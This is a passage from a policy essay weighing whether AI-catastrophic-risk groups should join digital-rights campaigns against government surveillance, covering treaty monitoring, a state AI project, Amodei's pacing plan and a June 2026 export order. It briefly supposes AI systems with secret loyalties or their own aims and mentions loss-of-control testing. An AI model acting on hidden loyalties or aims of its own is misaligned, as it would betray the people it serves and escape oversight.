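The number of people affected depends on how officials define a neighbouring field. The draft suggests that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI, the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. If agencies tracked all attendees, about 99% of them would be outside the critical group.

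Suppose a Chinese computer scientist who criticised the government now works at a university in Lyon. Under the agreement, Chinese officials could ask to interview this person and monitor their employment. French authorities could supervise the interview, but the scientist might still worry about relatives in China. Access Now runs a helpline for activists with such fears.

The search for undeclared chips would start with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. The draft then suggests interviewing people such as data-centre technicians, running sting operations against smugglers and encouraging whistleblowers to report hidden chips as a patriotic duty. It also suggests bundling location-tracking software with essential security updates. Digital-rights groups would have good reason to object, because people who suspect an update will track them may refuse it and leave their computers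 open to attack.

Countries would also use their spy agencies, including to intercept communications. The draft would give agencies another reason to use their existing interception powers, though it does not create new ones. Emails between the scientist in Lyon and an American colleague could end up in the Section 702 database, which would strengthen the case for requiring a warrant before anyone searched it for the colleague's name.

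Some of the draft's precedents would alarm digital-rights groups as well. It cites the fact that the US government "already conducts extensive surveillance (including against U.S. persons)" as evidence that similar powers exist. It also cites the export rules that restricted encryption until 1996. EFF fought those rules by supporting Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that such code was protected speech. A ban on publishing AI research would probably face the same challenge.

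Even these measures might not keep the monitoring narrow. A reader commenting on the forum post *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* argues that watching data centres will fail if developers learn to train models on scattered computers linked by the internet, and expects monitoring to become more invasive in response. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into such training methods. Christiano's distinction therefore works while the dangerous equipment stays scarce, but keeping it scarce may require monitoring the people who could make it cheap.

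### A single state-backed project

Supporters of a single AI project want it to end the race between companies and protect the most advanced models from theft. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people at most tasks. Others have proposed an international version to prevent a race between countries as well.

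Forethought tentatively opposed a single Western AI project that year. Combining the companies would end the race between them, but might intensify the one with China. Security could improve with government help, although a single project would attract more spies. Its main objection was that the project would concentrate power, since nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check what its leaders were doing.

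A single project is the hardest of the four proposals to reconcile with the alliance. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, it had to negotiate with a company that could refuse and explain its refusal to the public. If the government developed the models itself, it could settle such questions in secret. Digital-rights groups would lose a check on surveillance, though an unreliable one, and catastrophic-risk groups would see the government gain the exclusive access to powerful AI that Forethought warns about. Both have good reasons to oppose the project unless it has much stronger independent oversight than secret programmes usually get.

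### Amodei's plan

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei adopted the phrase for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

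*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the more detailed plan Amodei published on 30 November. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

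The plan would also limit the speed of progress. After developing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

Amodei's plan is the easiest of the four for digital-rights groups to accept, because it targets a few companies and does not require a list of researchers or a search for hidden chips. These groups also often demand independent scrutiny of powerful technology firms. The evaluators are the most likely source of trouble, because their employee-like access could include users' conversations. A government evaluator could then read private messages that the police might need a warrant to obtain. A law could prevent this by barring evaluators from users' data, or by requiring a court order before any of it went to another agency.

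### The order of 12 June

The harder objection is that a government able to halt a model can also coerce the company that makes it. It could threaten to halt the company's most valuable product unless the company dropped its limits on surveillance, and call the threat a safety measure. In June 2026, after the Pentagon had already retaliated against Anthropic over such limits, another department stopped some people from using Anthropic's newest models.

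Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reports that the directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, attributes the directive to the Commerce Department and says officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

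*Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. The government had not ordered that, but Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. An order that a company can obey only by shutting down a product works much like a ban. Controls on a model can also easily become controls on its users, since the alternative here was to collect their identity documents, which digital-rights groups would have disliked even more.

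It is unclear whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. A real weakness in the safeguards would have been serious, since Anthropic had judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for public release. But Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning, although it complied. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts. The models' successors were on public sale by November, so the government did not keep Anthropic's best models off the market permanently.

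Without published reasons, nobody outside the dispute could tell whether an order was justified or vindictive. The June order is therefore good evidence for the coercion objection, even if the officials who issued it were sincere. A less scrupulous government could issue the same order the next time an AI company refused to help it track protesters.

The June order also strengthens the case for part of Amodei's plan. He wants any decision to block a model to go through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which the order seems to have lacked. But his list of risks includes other national-security risks, a category broad enough to cover almost any complaint. Without a narrower definition, a law based on the plan could make orders like the one in June easier to defend in court.

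### Developers without a regulator

Supporters of regulation reply that leaving AI companies alone would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. They concede that a government could abuse the centralized chips, the monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but they think the current path is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule.

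Amodei argues against relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single careless one could endanger the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but does not want Amodei to have so much influence over the solution. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's distrust of the industry is an argument against letting companies set the pace, not against public regulation.

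The reply is a convincing argument for some regulation. Digital-rights groups already refuse to rely on a company's goodwill, as EFF did in Anthropic's case. But it doesn't justify any particular power as well, because it compares companies at their worst with a regulator that behaves well. Government and corporate power can also reinforce each other. A chief executive who needs officials' permission to release a model has a strong reason to give them what they want, including help with surveillance.

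### Courts, vetoes and expiry dates

Courts are the most familiar of several safeguards that could make these powers less dangerous. Judge Lin's rulings show that they can protect an AI company from retaliation. They would probably have been less useful in June, because the 2018 law on export controls exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. A law on blocking AI models should therefore explicitly allow a quick appeal to a judge who can see the secret evidence.

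A precise legal threshold would give that judge a standard to apply. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a confidential draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A government could not easily use that standard against a company that merely criticised it. One large cyberattack could cause that much damage, but officials would still have to show that the model made such an attack likely.

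Having several overseers helps only if they have different interests. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto each, which protects the two governments from each other but does much less for a researcher both want to silence. Independent scientists, judges or privacy regulators could protect individuals better, especially if they had to approve interviews and searches. Amodei's plan spreads authority differently. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and injured people to keep their right to sue. State regulators could then act if a federal agency favoured a company, although they could not easily overrule one that was too harsh.

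Public reporting is the easiest safeguard to introduce. A regulator could publish how many models it had blocked, the reasons in general terms, and how often courts had overturned its decisions. Some technical details would have to stay secret, because describing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But the government could have announced in June what type of danger it had found and which conditions Anthropic had to meet.

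Expiry dates would appeal most to the campaigners against Section 702, who have used that law's expiry date as leverage. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but a conference would review it every three years. Countries outside the Executive Council can attend and recommend changes, but only the Council can adopt amendments, and it needs consensus. Scher and colleagues have a reason for the unlimited duration, because a ban that lapsed by accident could restart the race to superintelligence. One compromise would be to keep the limits on training permanent but make the powers to interview researchers and search for chips expire unless each country's legislature renewed them.

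### Signatures and trust so far

No digital-rights group appears to have said publicly that it refused to sign a joint text or left a joint campaign because of any of these proposals. The ACLU, EFF and Access Now are absent from FLI's declaration, but they have not publicly explained why, so their absence is not good evidence that these proposals were the reason.

The timing of the joint letters suggests that any damage has been small. MIRI published its draft in November 2025, and four months later more than 100 organisations signed the letter on Section 702 alongside FLI and Encode. EPIC and CDT joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in another letter six days after the order against Anthropic. But MIRI signed neither letter, and both were an easy test of cooperation because they sought to restrain the government and didn't ask digital-rights groups to support new powers over AI. Amodei's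 plan is less than a week old, too recent to have had much effect.

Digital-rights groups may also have paid little attention to these ideas because a draft treaty that its drafters say lacks political support is less urgent than a vote on surveillance next week. They might pay more attention if governments took up the treaty. FLI would then be in a difficult position, because somebody would have to enforce the ban on superintelligence in the declaration it organised.

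An earlier test may come in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Stanton reports that the party's Senate leadership intends to make AI a top priority. If a bill gives government evaluators access to AI companies, FLI and Encode will have to decide whether to insist that evaluators get a warrant before reading what users have written.

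## Whether catastrophic-risk groups should join anti-surveillance campaigns

Signing joint letters in 2026 required very little of catastrophic-risk groups. Campaigning regularly against surveillance would take more staff, money and political goodwill, which the groups could otherwise use for research or for AI safety laws.

### The argument for joining

The case for joining has four premises:

1. Surveillance powers that governments build now would help anyone who later tried to seize or keep power.
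2. Legal limits are easier to win before agencies depend on the systems.
3. Digital-rights groups have members and courtroom skill that catastrophic-risk groups lack.
4. Many people already worry about surveillance, so a campaign would not have to persuade them from scratch.

If these claims are true, anti-surveillance campaigns are a promising way to make a power grab harder. But the campaigns might do just as well without catastrophic-risk groups, so this alone doesn't show that those groups should join.

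### How today's powers could serve a later ruler

A leader planning to cancel an election would want to find likely opponents early, and records collected for a harmless purpose could help. The Dutch population register recorded people's religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used it to find Jews.

Limits on collecting and merging data would probably delay a power grab more than limits on analysing data that the government already holds. Language models read text so cheaply that a leader who already had people's messages could start analysing them within weeks, whatever the law had said before. Camera networks, linked databases and years of stored location data take much longer to build up.

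### Acting before agencies depend on a system

San Francisco banned police face recognition when its police were not using it, whereas Congress has failed for 13 years to add a warrant requirement to Section 702, which the intelligence agencies say they rely on. But early limits do not always last, and Virginia's ban lasted only one year. Many cities have also dropped Flock's license plate readers after using them for years.

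Campaigners also tend to win after a scandal. Congress passed the Privacy Act after Watergate and the USA Freedom Act after Snowden's disclosures. A campaign that starts very early has no victims who can testify to legislators. The premise that campaigns do better when they start early is therefore only partly true, but it fits the present fairly well, because face recognition and merged databases have already harmed people who can testify, while most of the government's merged databases still involve little AI.

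### Members and lawyers

The ACLU has about 1.4 million supporters, and its charitable arm spent $71.7 million on legal work in the year to March 2025, according to the ACLU Foundation's *Form 990* (2026). The ACLU says it appears before the Supreme Court more often than any organisation except the Justice Department. EFF has members in 89 countries. It sued to protect the federal personnel records that DOGE had obtained and won a preliminary injunction in June 2025.

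Catastrophic-risk groups have nothing comparable. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

But digital-rights groups can use these strengths only for goals they share with catastrophic-risk groups. Someone who joined EFF to fight police surveillance may not care about secret loyalties in AI systems. The alliance would help catastrophic-risk groups win limits on government use of AI, but it probably wouldn't help with their other goals.

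### What the polls show

Three polls measured Americans' views on government surveillance. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March, Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters on the same days, and YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult citizens in mid-June.

| Pollster | Question | Favours privacy | Favours surveillance | Unsure |
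|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Should the government be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens"? | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Data for Progress | Should the government be able to compel AI companies to give it "unrestricted access" to technology for analysing citizens' personal data? | 66% | 29% | 6% |
| YouGov | Is collecting and analysing phone and internet data "justified as a way to combat terrorism and crime" or "an unnecessary intrusion"? | 59% | 20% | 21% |
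| YouGov | Do you support "banning the use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement agencies"? | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| YouGov | Would you sacrifice "more personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism"? | 38% | 34% | 28% |

The campaign groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and Demand Progress each commissioned one of the two March polls, which took place a week after the Pentagon said it would blacklist Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised its results in *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

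Question wording also affected the answers. After Morning Consult told people that "some experts warn" of unprecedented surveillance, 76 percent said they were concerned. When it asked about limits on the government's AI surveillance tools, 57 percent were in favour and 26 percent against. Support falls further when a question mentions a specific ban or a possible drawback, as two of YouGov's did.

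People also disagree about whom the government may watch. In YouGov's poll, 72 percent were concerned that the government could use surveillance against political opponents or to suppress dissent. Yet 54 percent found it acceptable for the government to monitor politicians' online activity, and 34 percent said the same about people who attend protests, both of whom someone planning a power grab would particularly want to watch.

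Public worry is therefore widespread but not very firm, and polls like these do not show whether it affects how people vote. Even so, surveillance is a much easier subject for a public campaign than human extinction, which came last among people's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll reported by Transformer.

Catastrophic-risk groups could also use the public's growing distrust of technology companies. In June 2026, 52 percent of voters polled considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 percent said the reverse, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). In 2019, 35 percent chose Big Tech. A campaign against both government surveillance and the companies that supply it might therefore appeal to more people than one against the government alone.

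### Partisanship and access to government

Many people in AI safety fear that their cause will become as partisan as climate change. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, said the movement must avoid this "at all costs". If a group that wants the Trump administration to test AI models also campaigns against ICE's use of spyware, officials may stop listening to it.

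The danger depends on the demand. Data for Progress asked three questions on which the parties differed by very different amounts:

- **Military use.** 67 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans opposed letting the government compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations.
- **Citizens' data.** 74 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed the same power for analysing citizens' personal data.
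- **Data brokers.** 80 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans wanted Congress either to restrict purchases of personal data when it renewed the foreign-surveillance law or not to renew the law at all.

A demand to close the data-broker loophole therefore carries much less partisan risk than a campaign about military AI. The partisan gap is wider when pollsters ask about mass surveillance in general. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that 63 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans considered AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, while 40 percent of Republicans considered it necessary for safety.

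Access to government is also less valuable than it may seem, because the rules it helps secure may not last. Transformer credits people working inside government with helping to secure transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but Trump later cancelled the order. Catastrophic-risk groups that want lasting rules need Congress, where some members of both parties oppose warrantless surveillance.

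The AI policy commentator Anton Leicht thinks that AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a popular movement could waste both. Leicht also thinks a movement that took up everyone's complaints about AI would eventually drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replied in Transformer's article that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups of voters will shape the result.

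Leicht's objection is convincing against a movement that also opposes data centres, chatbots for children and AI art, but much less so against a single demand about surveillance, particularly one that limits what a future power-seeker could do.

### Limited attention

Small research groups have few people to spare. Forethought planned to have 13 to 16 staff in 2026, so assigning one of them to surveillance policy would use 6 to 8 percent of its workforce, compared with less than 1 percent of EFF's.

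A warrant rule also does not stop a developer from building a secret loyalty into a model, and does very little about an AI system with its own aims. A serious campaign against surveillance would probably be a poor use of staff for an organisation that considers either of these the main danger, as MIRI does with uncontrolled AI. The case for joining is stronger for FLI and Encode, which already campaign publicly or lobby and worry about several kinds of risk.

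### 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to keep it in mind in their existing jobs rather than work on it directly. For people who are well placed to help, it says direct work is probably the best option. In September 2025 it knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk and one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

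80,000 Hours usually encourages people to work on neglected problems, but it is cautious here because badly executed plans could backfire. Talk of power grabs could alarm the people who stand to gain from them and lead them to organise against safeguards. It could also lead people to try to seize power because they expect a rival to do it first. 80,000 Hours recommends less hostile language and work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits.

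Anti-surveillance campaigns avoid most of these problems. Proposing a warrant requirement does not show anyone how to stage a coup, and the requirement would take power away from officials without giving it to executives. But if FLI advertised it as protection against a coup, officials might reasonably take this as an accusation and oppose it more strongly, so campaigners would do better to keep using the familiar privacy arguments. The advice still allows a modest contribution, since a group can support such a campaign without making it a main project.

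A funder at Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) was more ambitious in *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's forum post introducing the profile. The funder hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50".

Another reader complained that the profile's list of solutions left out a ban on artificial superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. The reader considered such a ban the best solution available, at least as a stopgap. Hadshar answered that less advanced AI might already allow dangerous concentrations of power, so a ban might have to cover AI that merely matches people at most tasks, and start quite soon.

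The reader's complaint was fair, because MIRI and FLI both support a ban and the profile could at least have weighed it. But Hadshar's reply is particularly strong when applied to surveillance. Reading a million people's messages does not require superintelligence, so a government could keep doing it under a ban. Enforcing the ban might also require new monitoring powers, as the previous section explained, so its supporters have a reason to want privacy rules in place first.

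### What another million dollars would buy

If the ACLU and EFF can already do this work, catastrophic-risk groups may add little by joining. Their accounts help to test this objection.

The spending figures for the ACLU Foundation and EFF (*Form 990*, 2026) come from tax filings. The Future of Life Institute's figures come from its audited accounts, and MIRI (2025) estimated its spending shortly before the end of the year.

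| Organisation | Year | Spending | $1 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU Foundation | To March 2025 | $245.5 million | 0.4% |
| EFF | To June 2025 | $25.8 million | 3.9% |
| FLI | 2025 | $46.2 million | 2.2% |
| MIRI | 2025 | $7.1 million | 14% |

More than half of FLI's spending was grants to others, and its total spending had risen from the $17.4 million that ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* gives for 2024. The ACLU's separate membership and lobbying organisation spent another $185.6 million, according to the ACLU's *Form 990* (2026), although some money may appear in both ACLU filings.

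EFF spent about $213,000 per employee, including overhead, so $1 million would pay for nearly five more people for a year. That team could run a lawsuit over purchased location data or write several supporting briefs. The ACLU Foundation could do similar work, but it took in $61.2 million more than it spent that year, so it probably would not need an outside donor.

Forethought sought $3.9 million, partly for more work on AI-enabled coups. An extra $1 million would pay for about three people there, which would enlarge the field by about 8 percent if "a few dozen" people worldwide means 40. The money would matter less at MIRI than the table suggests, because MIRI's reserves roughly tripled with the help of $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor (*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

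A donor whose only aim is to prevent power grabs would probably achieve more by giving the million to Forethought than to the ACLU or EFF. This judgement rests on how neglected Forethought's work is, not on measured results. Three more researchers might produce nothing that any government adopts, whereas a successful lawsuit would protect people immediately.

Smaller digital-rights groups have far less money than the ACLU. The Fight for the Future Education Fund reported total assets of $2.3 million in June 2025. EPIC's revenue in 2024 was $3.0 million, so another million would increase it by a third. A small group can also win a ruling with national effect, as EPIC did in its lawsuit over SAVE, although the Supreme Court later suspended that ruling. The objection that large organisations already do the work is therefore a good reason not to give money to the ACLU, but a much weaker reason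 to avoid the whole field.

### Why digital-rights groups might distrust the offer

People who made fortunes in technology fund much of AI safety. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its largest donors since 2000, including the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, and the Thiel Foundation. The foundation's creator, Peter Thiel, also co-founded Palantir, whose software helps ICE choose whom to deport. The page does not date the foundation's donations, and there is no evidence that they influenced MIRI's views on surveillance. But someone who is suing ICE could reasonably hesitate to work with an organisation that took the foundation's money.

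Digital-rights groups take money from the technology industry too. EFF thanks Fastly and DuckDuckGo for their support, and Access Now has accepted grants from Meta. But EFF depends less on any one source because it has many paying members, whereas FLI relies almost entirely on one donor and might have to abandon a joint campaign if that donor lost interest.

AI safety's close ties to AI companies are another reason for suspicion. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, asked people to imagine that climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies, and suggested that outsiders might think something had gone wrong. Safety researchers who move between campaign groups and companies that sell AI to the Pentagon may look like part of the industry to a digital-rights lawyer.

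Critics such as the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, also say that AI safety often favours abstract future scenarios over present harms that fall mostly on marginalised communities. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that solutions designed without "brown people" would not benefit him. A former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil". Their movement, which uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good, supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff.

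None of these critics speaks for a digital-rights group, so their views are indirect evidence of what the ACLU or EPIC thinks. But catastrophic-risk groups gave critics grounds for the complaint by staying out of the campaigns against police face recognition and the lawsuits over spyware and merged databases. These groups could earn some trust by helping with a case unrelated to advanced AI. They could also give money without any say in how the recipient uses it. A $1 million grant of this kind would have been less than 4 percent of what FLI gave away in 2025.

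### Letters, expertise and joint campaigns

Signing a letter takes a few hours and commits a group to very little. One more signature rarely matters when more than 100 organisations have signed, but FLI could make more difference if it persuaded some of its religious or conservative allies to sign too. Signing letters is also the safest choice for a small group such as Forethought, as long as nobody mistakes the letters for a campaign.

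Technical expertise would cost more to provide but would probably add the most. EFF has its own technologists, who make tools such as the tracker-blocker Privacy Badger, but digital-rights groups have less reason than catastrophic-risk groups to employ specialists in the most advanced models. These specialists could help draft a warrant rule that covers a language model reading every stored message as well as a government agent searching the messages for a name. They could also produce evidence for courts. For example, they could recruit 100 volunteers, buy location and browsing data about them with their consent, and ask a model to infer each person's religion, health and politics. The volunteers could then check the model's answers. The results would show a judge how much purchased data reveals and how often the model is wrong.

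At EFF's average cost, $1 million would pay for two such specialists for more than two years. Digital-rights lawyers would still choose the cases and the arguments, so they should worry less about outside control. The main danger is that a published experiment might help someone build a better surveillance system. Researchers could limit this risk by reporting results without releasing their software, and governments can already buy similar tools.

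A joint campaign could achieve more than a letter, but it would require shared demands, money and public messages, so disagreements about partisanship, funding and other AI policies would matter more. Cathy Rogers, a social-movement researcher, told Transformer that different kinds of climate groups work well together because they agree on one overall goal. Rogers was unsure whether groups concerned about AI could find such a goal, and suggested that they meet regularly to try. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, feared that allies who understood the subject poorly would overwhelm such an alliance. There is little reason to fear this from digital-rights groups, which know far more about surveillance than most safety researchers do.

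The most promising goal for a joint campaign is a law limiting the government's use of AI for domestic surveillance. Senator Slotkin's bill on military AI is a starting point, and digital-rights and catastrophic-risk groups could both support a version that also covered the FBI and ICE. FLI and Encode are the most likely catastrophic-risk partners, while MIRI and Forethought could advise without diverting many staff. The groups could first work together on evidence or the bill's wording, to see whether they can rely on each other before sharing a budget.
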